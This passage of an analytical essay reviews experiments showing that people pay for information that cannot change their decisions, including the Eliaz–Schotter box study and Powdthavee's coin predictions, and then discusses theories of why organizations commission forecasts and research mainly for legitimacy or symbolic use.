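No experiment here involved a board or a consultant, so how much weight managers would give a forecast in practice is a guess. But the loan problem suggests that the possibilities a client has in mind when commissioning a forecast matter as much as the result. A forecast of 5% growth is bad news to a board that waited to learn whether growth would be 5% or 10%, and good news to a board that feared 1%. Someone selling the forecast could exploit this. Princeton University's *More isn't always better when it comes to making a decision* (2002), a profile of Shafir, gives the example of a car salesman who goes to check whether a car includes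 a CD player and comes back with the excellent news that it does.

The obvious protection is to decide beforehand what to do after each possible result. Tversky and Shafir found that people obey the sure-thing principle once they know their preference under each outcome. Bastardi and Shafir gave 34 people both versions of the CD problem, one after the other, and only one person bought the player when the bill was known from the start but turned it down when the bill was uncertain at first.

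Even so, 56% of those 34 people chose to wait. Knowing what they would do kept waiting from changing their choice, but most of the delay remained. An organization that commissions a study to put off a decision would not want to remove the delay. For everyone else, a visible cost of waiting may reduce it more. When Duncan and colleagues raised the fee for holding the CD player overnight from $5 to $25, the share of people who waited to hear about the repair bill fell from 35% to 3%.

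## Why people pay for information they cannot use

The fee for holding the CD player was hypothetical, so it can't show what people would really pay for useless information. Economists and psychologists have also sold such information for real money, in choices simple enough that buyers should notice it can't help them. Many people buy it, though fewer do when the price goes up.

### Two boxes and a fee

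In the globoma and Hawaii problems, people may have mistaken a useless fact for a useful one. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, wanted to rule out that mistake. They hid $20 in one of two boxes, A and B, and asked undergraduates at New York University to pick one. Anyone who picked the right box kept the money.

A computer chose one of two urns with equal probability, drew a ball from it, and put the $20 in the box named on the ball. Subjects knew how many of the 100 balls in each urn were marked A, but not which urn the computer had chosen. They could pay a fee to find out before picking a box.

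Suppose Urn I has 100 A balls, while Urn II has 60 A balls and 40 B balls. One urn is chosen with equal probability, and a ball drawn from it determines whether box A or box B holds $20. Someone who does not pay to learn which urn was chosen knows that box A has an 80% chance of holding the money. Someone who pays learns that the chance is either 100% or 60%, and should pick box A in both cases. Expected winnings are 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $12 = $16 with the information and 0.8 × $20 = $16 without it, so the value of information is zero. This holds whatever the person's attitude to risk, because both boxes offer the same prize and A always offers the better chance of it. Both urns had more than 50 A balls in every version of the problem, and the instructions emphasized this in bold.

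Each subject faced 15 situations, which differed in the contents of the urns and in the fee. The computer then picked one situation to play for real. Subjects started with $4 to spend on fees and kept whatever they did not spend. With the urns described above, 18 of the 23 subjects (78%) agreed to pay $0.50, and 35% agreed to pay $4, a quarter of their expected winnings. All 23 then chose box A.

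More people paid when the answer could change their beliefs more. At a price of $0.50, 48% paid when the urns had 60 and 51 A balls, and 74% paid when they had 100 and 51, so the subjects were not clicking at random. They may have spent the $4 more freely than their own savings because they had received it only minutes earlier, but they could have taken it home.

### Paying before the choice but not after it

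Eliaz and Schotter suspected that people pay for information that cannot change their choice because they like to feel sure when they choose. They call this the confidence effect. The same purchases could have two other explanations. People might not have worked out that they would choose box A after either answer, which is the disjunction effect, or they might like to get news early.

Eliaz and Schotter tested for the disjunction effect by asking 21 new subjects which box they would choose if the computer had used Urn I, which they would choose if it had used Urn II, and only then whether they wanted to pay to learn which urn it had used. They tested for a taste for early news by asking another 21 subjects to choose a box first, then offering to sell them the same information before they found out whether they had won.

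| A balls in Urn I and Urn II | Fee | Paid in the original version | Paid after naming a box for each urn | Paid after choosing a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | $0.50 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| 100 and 51 | $0.50 | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| 100 and 60 | $2 | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| 100 and 51 | $2 | 57% | 33% | 0% |
| 100 and 60 | $4 | 35% | 19% | 0% |
| 100 and 51 | $4 | 26% | 29% | 0% |

When people had to think about each answer, fewer paid, but many still did. Eliaz and Schotter found a statistically significant drop in only one situation, and concluded that behaviour was surprisingly similar in the two versions. With about 20 people in each group, though, a test would miss a fairly large difference. Across the five situations with a $0.50 fee, the average share who paid fell from 63% to 47%, with a drop in every situation. Roughly a quarter of the $0.50 purchases therefore seem to have come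 from people who had not thought the choice through. In the situation with 100 and 60 A balls, everyone who still paid $0.50 had just stated that they would choose box A whatever the answer.

Almost nobody paid for the information when it was offered after they had chosen a box. Eliaz and Schotter take this as evidence against a taste for early news, and against the worry that subjects bought the information because an experimenter was offering it. The second inference is weaker, because only an offer made just before a choice can look like a hint about it. Still, subjects knew that the information could not change their choice of box, and several explained clearly in a questionnaire why they had paid. One wrote, "I paid the fee to give me confidence in my decision". Another had bought a "sense of security" while recognising that it might be false or unnecessary.

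The model behind the confidence effect adds one term to ordinary expected payoff. If θ is the probability someone assigns to winning when they choose, their satisfaction is θ + v(θ), where v rises faster as θ approaches 1. If v(θ) = θ², then without the information θ is 0.8 and v is 0.64. With the information, θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, and the average of v is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The chance of winning is 80% in both cases, but this person would pay a little for the information because it raises the average of v.

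Another 32 subjects faced three equally likely urns and could pay to ask whether the computer had used one of them, either the best, the middle or the worst. In every situation, at least as many people asked about the worst urn as about the best. When the urns ranged from 100 A balls down to about half that number and the fee was $0.50, 56% paid, and 72% of those who paid asked about the worst urn. They apparently wanted to rule out bad news more than to confirm good news.

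Eliaz and Schotter present the preference for ruling out bad news as a prediction of their model, but it does not follow from the assumption that v rises faster and faster. Suppose the urns have 100, 80 and 60 A balls. If v(θ) = θ², asking about the best urn is worth exactly as much as asking about the worst. If v(θ) = θ³, asking about the best urn is worth slightly more, 0.562 against 0.558. The preference is therefore a finding about these subjects, which the model can accommodate only if v has a more specific shape.

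Practice did little to stop people from buying information they couldn't use. When 24 people faced the same situation 20 times with a $0.50 fee, they made 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five. Half of them never paid, but the group still bought the information in 33% of all rounds.

### News about a prize that nobody can change

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, removed the choice that people in the box experiment could feel confident about. Their 80 participants, split between two experiments, played lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While waiting for the result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time, each red or black. Participants could pick which of two sets of cards to watch. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards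 meant a loss. The cards in the other set looked the same but were unrelated to the result.

The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. In the first experiment the wait lasted 18 seconds, and the informative cards could only shorten the uncertainty. Participants chose them in 44% of trials. The four prices were equally common, so even if participants always chose the informative cards when they were free, they must also have chosen them in at least about a quarter of the trials where they had a price. On average they gave up 2.9% of the money they could have won. Demand varied a lot between participants, but the average stayed about the same over the seven blocks.

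Bennett and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In the first, participants cared only about money. The second added a penalty for each moment they spent in uncertainty, and it fit the choices of 37 of the 40 participants better. In the second experiment, participants were somewhat more willing to pick the informative set when its cards turned over faster, but speed affected their choices much less than price did.

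These participants paid for early news with nothing left to decide. This does not necessarily contradict Eliaz and Schotter's conclusion, because the lowest fee in the box experiment was ten times the highest price that Bennett and colleagues charged. People who would pay a cent or two to end 18 seconds of suspense may well refuse to pay 50 cents to end a shorter wait. When Eliaz and Schotter added a delay between the choice and the result in a follow-up, more people paid, though the increase could easily have been due to chance. People probably do like early news, but not enough to explain why they pay $2 or $4 before choosing a box.

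Many people also prefer information that is likely to be good news. Suppose someone will receive the sum of two random prizes and can learn one of them now. If they only want to reduce their uncertainty about the total, they should ask about the prize with the wider range, whatever its average. Of 257 people who faced many such pairs, 43 followed this rule and ignored the average. Another 127 favoured both a wider range and a higher average, and 45 cared only about the higher average. When the amounts were losses, people tended to ask about the smaller expected loss. In a separate task, they would pay only a small amount for early news.

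People may be paying partly for something other than information. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024) describes an experiment in which people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards and 0.72 cents for information about rewards that were already certain. So only about a third of the price depended on the reward being uncertain. Some people may prefer the option that comes with a message, or dislike waiting with nothing to look at. At prices of a cent or so, these motives are hard to tell from curiosity.

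### Paying for predictions of coin tosses

Organizations usually buy forecasts from sources with a track record, but nobody in these experiments did. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) came closer in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, where 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin tosses. So that nobody would suspect the coins were unfair, the students supplied them and took turns tossing them in front of everyone.

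Each student had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction of one toss. Before each toss, a student could pay 10 tokens to open its envelope. Those who didn't pay opened it for free afterwards and could see whether the prediction had been right. Students in Thailand started with 100 tokens and those in Singapore with 300. A winning bet paid double, and 50 tokens were worth a little under one US dollar.

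The experimenters could not predict the tosses. They gave half the students a prediction of heads and the other half a prediction of tails, then split each half the same way for the next toss, and so on. However the coins fell, about half the students received a correct first prediction, a quarter received two in a row, and 23 of the 378 received four in a row.

In the first round, 55 students bought a prediction. Powdthavee and Riyanto excluded them because they may have believed from the start that someone could predict a coin toss. Among the rest, about 9% bought a prediction after seeing one that was correct, and 43% after seeing four. Only 1% to 4% bought one after seeing a mix of correct and wrong predictions. Of those who had seen four wrong predictions, 17% bought one, perhaps because a source that is always wrong would be as useful as one that is always right.

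Most buyers followed the predictions. In the last three rounds they also bet between 27% and 51% more than students who had not bought predictions, which is hard to explain if they bought them for fun. Scoring well on a statistics test did not detectably protect students.

A student who has just seen four correct predictions of coin tosses in a row might reasonably suspect that the experimenters have a trick, and even a slight suspicion can make it sensible to buy the next prediction. Suppose the student thinks at the start that there is a 1% chance of a trick that makes the predictions always right. The chance of four correct predictions without a trick is 1 in 16, so after seeing four the student should raise the probability of a trick to about 14%. The next prediction then has a 57% chance of being right. For a student who cares only about expected winnings, buying it for 10 tokens is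 worthwhile if they plan to bet more than about 72. After only two correct predictions, the same student would have to bet almost 260 tokens to justify the price.

The experimenters used a trick, but it did not make the envelopes' predictions of the next toss any more reliable. When Powdthavee and Riyanto asked the students in Singapore for their reasons, buyers who had seen only correct predictions mostly cited that accuracy and did not mention trickery. One student whose run of correct predictions had ended wrote, "I am stupid to buy it".

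If buyers are misled about where the predictions come from, explaining the trick should make them less likely to buy. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) tested this in *When Transparency Fails* with 750 students in Singapore. They repeated the original experiment with one group. Before the first toss, they showed another group a diagram of how they had split the predictions. Two more groups could get a prediction by giving the same 10 tokens to the charity CARE International.

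| How students could get the next prediction | Got it after three correct | Got it after four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for it, with no explanation | 27% | 36% |
| Pay for it, having seen how the predictions were split | 12% | 16% |
| Donate, with no explanation | 68% | 90% |
| Donate, having seen how the predictions were split | 32% | 45% |

The explanation cut purchases by more than half, and a run of three correct predictions no longer had a detectable effect on buying. Only 44 students in the whole experiment saw four correct predictions, so each figure in the last column comes from about a dozen people. But the pattern suggests that much of the demand in the original experiment came from a false belief that the right facts can correct.

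The donations are harder to interpret. People may enjoy giving, but that would not explain why the share who gave depended on how accurate the envelopes had been. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some students hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. Acting on that hope cost little, since 10 tokens were worth about 20 Singapore cents.

Unlike in the coin experiment, some forecasters in a real market do have skill, so four correct calls in a row can be evidence of it. How strong that evidence is depends on how many forecasters started. If 16 people each toss a coin to predict whether the economy will grow faster or slower in each of four years, on average one of them will be right every time. Powdthavee and Riyanto point out that a financial firm could exploit this deliberately by launching several funds of randomly chosen stocks and advertising the ones that happened to beat the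 market. A buyer who sees only those funds doesn't know how many others the firm launched, and so can't judge whether their record shows skill.

### What the explanations predict

Economists have several theories of why someone would want news that can't help them. In Kreps and Porteus's 1978 model, people care about when they learn an outcome as well as what it is. As Bennett and colleagues note, the model describes a preference for early news without giving a psychological reason for it. Caplin and Leahy (2001) supply a reason by counting feelings such as hope and dread as part of a person's welfare. On their view, someone who will hear next month whether they have won a prize gets some pleasure or pain from the prospect now.

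George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity is the discomfort of noticing a gap in one's knowledge. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (2021), by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, develops this idea into a formal theory. In the theory, people don't mind most gaps in their knowledge because they are not thinking about them, and they become curious when a question catches their attention. A question gets more attention if something in the situation brings it to mind, or if it is important, meaning that the person's welfare depends heavily on the answer, even when knowing the answer is no use.

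| Explanation | Would people pay with nothing left to choose? | What would raise demand? | When would they refuse free news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief that the news will help | No | A lucky track record, or not thinking through each answer | Never |
| Confidence effect | No | News that moves the chance of being right further | Never, in Eliaz and Schotter's model |
| Taste for early news | Yes | More uncertainty to resolve | If they prefer to find out late |
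| Hope and dread | Yes | Outcomes they have strong feelings about | If dread of a bad answer outweighs hope of a good one |
| Information gap | Yes, even for trivia | A question that feels important or has just come up | If they dislike thinking about the subject |

No single row of the table explains all the results. The confidence effect fits the collapse in demand after people had chosen a box, and the theories listed below it fit the sales to people waiting for a 20-cent lottery. A false belief fits the drop in demand after the coin diagram.

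Golman and colleagues tested the information-gap theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people, who could find out the answer to a riddle or their score on a test. Neither could help with any decision. People were keener to find out when the question seemed more important and when it had come up more recently. They were also keener to see their test scores when they expected to have done well.

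Riddles are the strongest evidence against theories that use hope and dread to explain the demand for information people cannot use, because people want to know the answer to a riddle but have no hopes or fears about it. Theories based only on probabilities also have trouble explaining why curiosity depends on recency, since the passage of time does not change the odds of any answer. Golman and colleagues give the example of two football games that go into overtime with the same chances of a win. A fan who has watched one game from the start and has just switched on the other will be more curious about the first.

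Forecast sellers can make clients curious by raising a question. A client who had not been thinking about a recession may start to wonder about one after a phone call that mentions it, and may then pay for a forecast out of curiosity, whether or not the client could act on it.

### Why people refuse information they could use

A theory in which people can enjoy news for its own sake also allows them to dislike it. Golman and colleagues note that people often decline medical tests that could guide their treatment, even when they could get the result by ticking a box while giving blood. Under Good's proof, a lone decision-maker has no reason to decline such a test.

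A small change to the confidence model can explain why someone would avoid a test. Suppose someone's feelings about their chance θ of good health follow the square root of θ, so that each further drop hurts more than the last. They believe the chance is 80%, and a test is equally likely to move it to 100% or 60%. Their feelings are worth 0.894 without the test and an average of 0.887 with it, so they would rather not know. They would take the test only if it improved a decision by more than the difference.

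A person with this curve would avoid news whether they expected it to be good or bad. If their chance of good health were only 20%, they would refuse a test that might raise it to 40% or lower it to zero. Yet people tend to seek news they expect to be good and avoid news they expect to be bad. Golman and colleagues credit this objection to Eliaz and Spiegler and think it counts against many models of hope and dread.

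One explanation is that news makes people think about a subject more, at least for a while. Suppose an employee has an unread evaluation from her manager. A good evaluation would feel like +10 to her and a bad one like −10, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is good. Her feelings about it then average −4. She can't expect the news itself to change that average, because she can't predict a pleasant surprise. But if reading the evaluation makes her think about the subject twice as much, the average falls to −8. If she instead thinks a good evaluation is 70% likely, reading it raises the average from +4 to +8.

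Curiosity gives the employee who expects bad news a reason to read her evaluation, but if satisfying it is worth 3 to her, she still loses 1 by reading. She will leave it unread unless the feedback would improve her work enough to be worth more than 1 to her. Her optimistic colleague would pay up to 7 to read an evaluation that contained no useful advice. Both are responding to the same feelings, and neither gives much thought to how they would use the information.

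Refusing useful news can cost far more than buying useless news. In the plant example, a manager who buys the 70% forecast wastes only the fee. A manager who has championed the plant for years and dreads hearing that demand will be low might turn down the 90% forecast, even if it were free, and cost the firm the 6.6 that the forecast is worth. None of these experiments involved managers, but the theory predicts that the same person could be keen on forecasts that cannot change the plan and wary of those that might.

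### Whether paying is a mistake

People buy tickets to a football match because they enjoy finding out who wins, not because they expect to make better decisions afterwards. If the participants who watched the informative cards disliked 18 seconds of suspense, spending about 3% of their winnings to shorten it seems like a similar purchase. Decision theory can show that the information has no value for a choice, but not that the buyer is wrong to want it. On this view, paying for useless information is consumption, and the price reflects how much the buyer enjoys knowing.

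That defence fails for buyers who think the information will improve their decision. Many of the students who bought coin predictions seem to have thought so, because they placed larger bets after buying and far fewer bought once they understood the trick. In the box experiment, about a quarter of the cheap purchases disappeared when people thought through each answer, and those were probably mistakes too. The other three quarters look more like consumption, because those buyers had just named the same box for both urns, and about half of all subjects still wanted to pay $0.50.

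Buyers who know that information is useless can still be harmed if it then changes their decision, as it did in the loan problem. In the box experiment, all the baseline subjects chose box A whatever they had learned, so those who paid lost only the fee.

It is also uncertain how much the buyer gains. People pay to relieve curiosity or avoid regret, and the offer itself may have caused both. One subject in the box experiment paid partly to avoid being disappointed with themselves if they declined and then picked the wrong box, a worry they could not have had if nobody had offered to sell the information. Similarly, students who declined a coin prediction opened the envelope after the toss and saw what they had missed, and Powdthavee and Riyanto suggest that some bought to avoid this regret. In such cases, the price measures how much better off buyers are than if they had refused the offer,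 which can be more than they gained from receiving it. A seller who raises a worry and then charges to relieve it may leave the customer worse off than if there had been no offer.

The consumption defence covers only people who spend their own money, or who spend other people's with their consent. A patient who pays for a scan for peace of mind is buying something they value, but a doctor who orders the same scan for the doctor's own peace of mind leaves the patient or the insurer with the bill. Similarly, if a manager would feel better signing the contract for the plant with a 70% forecast in hand, the manager gets the reassurance and the owners pay for it. The box experiment suggests checking for this motive by asking whether the manager would still want the forecast after signing.

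If a nervous manager would otherwise put off a plant worth 30 until the opportunity had passed, the owners might still agree to pay 2 for a forecast that gets the contract signed. But they would be paying to end the delay, which a firm deadline might do for free, and they would have no reason to care whether the forecast was accurate.

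## Why organizations collect more information than they use

A manager may want a forecast to feel better about signing a contract. Organizations have other reasons to want information, because the people who request a report, write it, read it and answer for the decision are often different people. Organizations collect facts that nobody uses, request reports that nobody reads, and sometimes decide before the requested information arrives, yet they keep asking for more. *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) starts from this pattern, which is hard to explain if organizations want information only to make good choices.

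Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog essay on the paper, describes what people would do if they gathered information only to reduce uncertainty about a choice. They would collect it before choosing, use everything relevant, look at what they had before asking for more, and ignore anything irrelevant. People in organizations often break all of these rules.

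People can't read everything, and some information turns out to be irrelevant, which explains why they leave reports unread but not why they order new ones. Feldman and March offered several further explanations, some of which make the excess look sensible.

### Who gains from gathering

The people who gather information are often not the people who use it. A sales manager wants the few figures relevant to a sales decision, while the IT department that supplies them tends to care about volume. If the department gains standing by supplying more, and the sales manager has to sort through it all, the organization will produce more information than anyone would buy with their own money.

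Decision-makers also collect too much information because they know that many of their choices will look wrong in hindsight and want to anticipate as many outcomes as they can. Penalties for failure strengthen this motive.

Organizations also collect information to watch for problems. They compare sales with targets and log working hours, and most of these figures never lead to action. Almost every reading from a smoke detector leads to no action either, but the detector is still worth having.

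Other information comes from people who want a particular decision. Suppose the firm that is considering the plant gets its 90% forecast from a sales division that wants the plant built. An honest forecast is worth 6.6 to the firm. If the division reports high demand for half of its forecasts of low demand, the forecast is worth only 3.3. If it always reports high demand, the forecast is worth nothing. The board then has a reason to commission a second forecast, which it would not need if the division were honest. If the finance division opposes the plant, it has a reason to produce a third. Feldman and March thought that contests like this cause an oversupply of information, and that decision makers would be "curiously unwise" to take it at face value.

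### A sign of a proper decision

Feldman and March's "Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol" explains the excess information as a sign of good decision-making. People in modern organizations believe that good decisions rest on information and analysis. Outsiders often can't tell whether a choice was good before the results come in, and even then the results may owe a lot to luck. But they can see whether the people responsible gathered information, and more information looks like more care. According to Eight to Late, a larger volume of information also brings more credibility, provided the presentation is attractive. Information is used symbolically when people gather or display it to show that they decided properly, rather than to help them decide.

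A sign like this can persist after it stops being useful. Suppose half the managers in a firm prepare their decisions carefully, and the board cannot see which half. At first, 90% of the careful managers commission a study and only 30% of the careless ones do. The board should then put the chance that a manager is careful at 75% if it sees a study and 12.5% if it doesn't. Careless managers notice this and start commissioning studies too, until 85% of them do. A study now raises the board's estimate only from 50% to 51%, but the lack of one still lowers it to 40%. Managers therefore keep commissioning studies that gain them almost nothing, because the first to stop would look less careful.

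The board in this example may know that studies have become routine and still wonder about the one manager who has none.

### Adopting what a proper organization has

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan had already given a similar account of organizations as a whole in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that modern societies share ideas about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department, safety rules or a research unit. Organizations adopt these because investors, courts, customers and their own staff expect them, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan call such ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results. Following them gives an organization legitimacy, which helps it get money and survive.

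One of their examples is close to a commissioned forecast. As economics became a profession, firms began to benefit from employing economists and producing econometric analyses (statistical studies of economic data). "Though no one may read, understand, or believe them", these analyses help legitimize the organization's plans in the eyes of investors, customers and staff. Managers can also cite them in their defense after a failure.

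A practice adopted for appearance can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan think organizations usually solve this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the official practice separate from what people do every day. For example, a company can have a forecasting unit that its planners never consult. Meyer and Rowan also expect organizations that depend on outside confidence, such as schools and government bodies, to avoid inspecting their own results closely. If this is right, an organization that buys forecasts for legitimacy should show little interest in checking, a few years later, whether they came true.

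### Kinds of research use

In a 1979 article, Carol Weiss described seven things it can mean for officials to use research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes them. The last column below adds the decision-theory test of whether different findings could have led to a different choice.

| Weiss's model | What happens | Could different findings have changed a choice? |
|---|---|---|
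| Knowledge-driven | A discovery leads to an application | Yes |
| Problem-solving | Findings help officials choose a means to an agreed goal | Yes |
| Interactive | Officials weigh research with what journalists, planners and interest groups tell them | Yes, as one influence among many |
| Political | People who have already taken a side cite the findings that support it | Rarely, though they may strengthen one side |
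| Tactical | An agency points to the fact that it is doing research, to deflect criticism or gain prestige | No |
| Enlightenment | Ideas spread slowly and change how people see an issue | Yes, but it is hard to say which choice |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other and follow the same fashions | Sometimes |

Officials who commission a study usually describe it in terms of the second model. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect research to be used this way often, because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must also identify what the decision-makers need to know. The research must then fit their circumstances, give clear and well-supported findings, arrive while they are still deciding, and be understandable without offending strong political interests.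 If each of these eight conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold for about one study in six.

Weiss thought that most social research influences policy by enlightenment rather than by direct use in a decision. Conaway, who has worked on linking education research and policy, also thinks enlightenment is far more common. Such indirect influence makes the value of any one study very hard to measure, and it gives a convenient defence to anyone whose study changed nothing. Weiss also thought the process was unreliable, because wrong generalizations can spread along with right ones and sensational work can crowd out important work.

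In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Christina Boswell asks why governments keep paying for research they seem not to use. In the early 2000s, the UK civil service spent around £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research, while critics repeatedly complained that policy ignored the findings. People usually blame electoral pressure, officials who lack the time or skill to use research, or researchers who write about the wrong things. Boswell accepts that each explanation is partly true, but points out that none explains why officials would keep commissioning research they cannot use.

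Boswell argues that research has two symbolic functions besides its practical one. It can serve a legitimizing function by showing that an organization has expertise and so deserves its budget and powers, or a substantiating function by supporting a position the organization already holds. Ideas on Europe's *The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process* describes a similar use of expert groups, which the Commission may convene to gain and signal support for the policies it prefers.

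The two functions create demand for different kinds of forecast. An organization that wants legitimacy needs a forecast from a respectable source, almost regardless of what it predicts, while one that wants support needs a favourable prediction and may keep buying forecasts until it gets one. If demand for the plant's product is going to be low, a single forecast that is 70% accurate has a 30% chance of wrongly predicting high demand. If the managers commission three such forecasts independently, the chance that at least one will be favourable is 66%. An outsider who sees only a favourable forecast will give it too much weight.

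Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, also suggests when to expect each use. Organizations judged by their results have more reason to use research to improve those results, while those judged by what they say and decide have more reason to use it for legitimacy, especially if their position is insecure. Substantiating use should appear when people disagree about a policy but agree that evidence should settle the matter. If they think that votes or values should settle it, a study is not much help in arguing for a position.

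### What researchers found inside organizations

Langley (1989) studied the purposes of formal analysis, meaning the systematic study of an issue, in the strategic decisions of three organizations. *Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (Langley, 1991) concluded that calculation and argument are inseparable, and that the more people need to deal with each other, the more analysis they may need. This contradicts the common assumption that an organization that produces a lot of analysis decides by calculation and not by argument.

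In *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Langley noted that conflict and uncertainty seemed to make people produce more analysis, sometimes with limited effect on the decision. Other researchers had argued that formal analysis suits situations with little conflict or uncertainty. Both claims could be true, since people may produce the most analysis in the situations where it helps least.

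The effect of uncertainty could be rational, because a forecast is most useful to a firm that is close to its decision threshold. The effect of conflict is more revealing. If two directors disagree about whether the firm should be in this business at all, a demand forecast will not settle the question, and any extra studies they commission are probably meant to persuade each other. However, three organizations are too few to show how common this is.

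Alan Meyer's *Mingling Decision Making Metaphors* (1984) reports a larger study of how hospitals chose which medical equipment to buy. Over six years, a team studied 25 organizations and 300 budget choices, and interviewed 378 people. Government agencies scrutinized these purchases and could refuse some of them, so the budgets almost always included demand forecasts and cost-benefit analyses.

In some cases, analysts raised their demand estimates and forecast lucrative returns after the hospital had installed the equipment, too late to inform the purchase. Doctors who had vigorously opposed a machine suddenly saw its medical value, and committees with elected members approved decisions that others had already made. Alan Meyer gives these as examples but does not report their share of the 300 choices, so the study shows that such forecasts exist but not how common they are.

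Doctors judged a machine by what it would do for patients, and finance staff by what it would earn. Others cared about who backed it or how it fitted the hospital's mission. These judgments often conflicted, so people negotiated. The study also suggests that, once they had a deal, the late forecasts helped make the official reasons consistent again, because a better demand forecast brought the financial case into line. Alan Meyer found no particular type of hospital or decision-maker that tended to do this. Each decision mixed practical and symbolic steps differently, so it is risky to label a whole organization as one that uses forecasts or one that only displays them.

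Boswell studied the European Migration Network, a body that produced only information. The European Commission's department for justice and home affairs set it up in 2002 to supply research that would improve EU policy on immigration and asylum. Boswell interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten, observed three meetings and read the documents. Boswell chose the department as a likely place to find symbolic use of research, because it had to keep defending its role against national governments and rarely saw the effects of its own policies. Boswell does not present the department as typical.

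At first the network had no clear purpose. Its first big study, on the impact of immigration on Europe's societies, was far too ambitious, and many national reports came in late. The Commission cancelled a planned launch after the summary of those reports proved highly controversial. A study of how countries receive asylum seekers came out after the relevant directive had taken effect. Few staff in the department, apart from the handful who ran the network, knew about its studies, and staff used other sources when they drafted legislation. Meanwhile the Commission printed what one official called "nice shiny looking brochures" and sent them to members of the European Parliament, governments and campaign groups.

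There is evidence on the other side too. From about 2004 the Commission chose narrower topics and timed some studies to come out before its own proposals. Boswell found that officials in the department that paid for the reports viewed the network differently depending on their jobs. Those who ran it stressed how useful it was for policy, while senior officials were more interested in how it could support the Commission's positions.

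Officials may also ignore a study that nobody meant as a symbol. The sociologists Corwin and Louis found that public bodies often ignore evaluations because no identifiable person needs them. What happens to such an evaluation depends on who holds which position in the organization, and its sponsors' hidden motives explain little.

### Information kept for a decision nobody has thought of yet

An organization that gathers information with no decision in mind may be preparing for decisions it cannot predict. Suppose a market-monitoring service costs a firm 1 a year and gives it the equivalent of the 90% forecast whenever it has to decide on a plant at short notice. That forecast is worth 6.6, so the service is worth buying if the chance of such a decision is above about 15% a year. At exactly 15%, there is still a 44% chance that the firm will go five years without using the service, so an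 auditor who found five years of unread reports could easily mistake a sensible purchase for a wasteful one.

This defence works only if the firm could not get the information in time once it needed it. If it could commission the same forecast in a week for a similar price, the monitoring would add very little. The information must also stay useful until the firm needs it. A record of demand over the past twenty years stays useful and may be impossible to reconstruct later, but much of what organizations commission is closer to a forecast of next year's demand, which is useless in two years.

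### When the symbol does some good

Symbolic use can also bring real benefits. Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, note that the outsiders organizations depend on for resources look for visible signs of efficiency. An organization that displays those signs may get a loan or grant it would not otherwise have got. Meyer and Rowan add that outward displays of confidence can make staff more committed to getting the work done behind the scenes. They take no position on whether this leaves society better off. They are right to be cautious, because if a bank lends to one firm because of its projections but rejects an equally good firm without any, the first firm's gain is mostly the second firm's loss.

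Coordination is a stronger case, because it can benefit everyone. If the production department plans for 100 units and the sales department plans for 60, the firm loses money whatever demand turns out to be. A shared forecast removes the mismatch even if it is not very accurate. A forecast can also help people accept a decision they dislike, if they believe someone considered their objections. This fits Langley's link between social interaction and analysis, since a written study gives people something in common to argue about when many of them have to agree.

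The Commission hoped for something similar from the migration network. It chose to study migrants working in health care, a subject that a senior official called "totally explosive", partly because it hoped that discussion among the national members would show where the problems lay. If that worked, the reactions to the study would be useful whatever it found.

These benefits are a reason to commission something, but they do not justify paying for accuracy. A forecast coordinates two departments because both use it, and last year's figure plus 2% might do just as well. The owners should therefore compare the price of the forecast with the cheapest other way to get the same agreement, as they would if paying to end a nervous manager's delay.

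### How to tell a stockpile from a display

Counting unread reports won't distinguish a prudent stockpile from a symbolic one, because both consist mostly of unread reports. Boswell suggests looking at whether decision-makers help choose the research topics and use the findings, and at how much the organization publicizes its research. An organization that wants research only to improve its work should not care whether others see it using research. The table extends these criteria to information that people say they are keeping for later.

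| What to observe | Kept for a future decision | Kept for show |
|---|---|---|
| A decision comes up that the information bears on | People consult it before they decide | People ignore it, or cite it afterwards |
| Nobody outside will ever hear about it | They still want it | They lose interest |
| It goes out of date | Someone updates it or throws it away | It stays in the file |
| A cheaper source answers the same questions | They switch | They stay with the more prestigious one |

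The first row is the strongest evidence against the stockpile explanation, which holds that people will use the stored information when they need it. When officials drafting legislation needed information, most of them went elsewhere instead of using the migration network. The brochures are weaker evidence, since a useful service also has to advertise to keep its funding. In the hospitals, analysts produced the revised forecasts after the decision, too late for anyone to use them in making it.

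An experiment could test the second row by telling some managers that nobody else would see a forecast or know they had bought it, then comparing how much they and other managers would pay for it. Both groups would still be curious and want to feel sure, so the difference would measure demand that depends on an audience.

Meyer and Rowan proposed an experiment to test whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. If they did, the reason would be unclear, because the projections might contain new information about the firms' prospects. A better experiment would give every loan officer the same plan and sales figures, and give half of them an extra projection that only repeats those figures in econometric language. If that half lent more, they would be rewarding the appearance of analysis, or what they thought it revealed about the managers, since they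 would have learned nothing more about sales.

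## Forecasts as protection against blame

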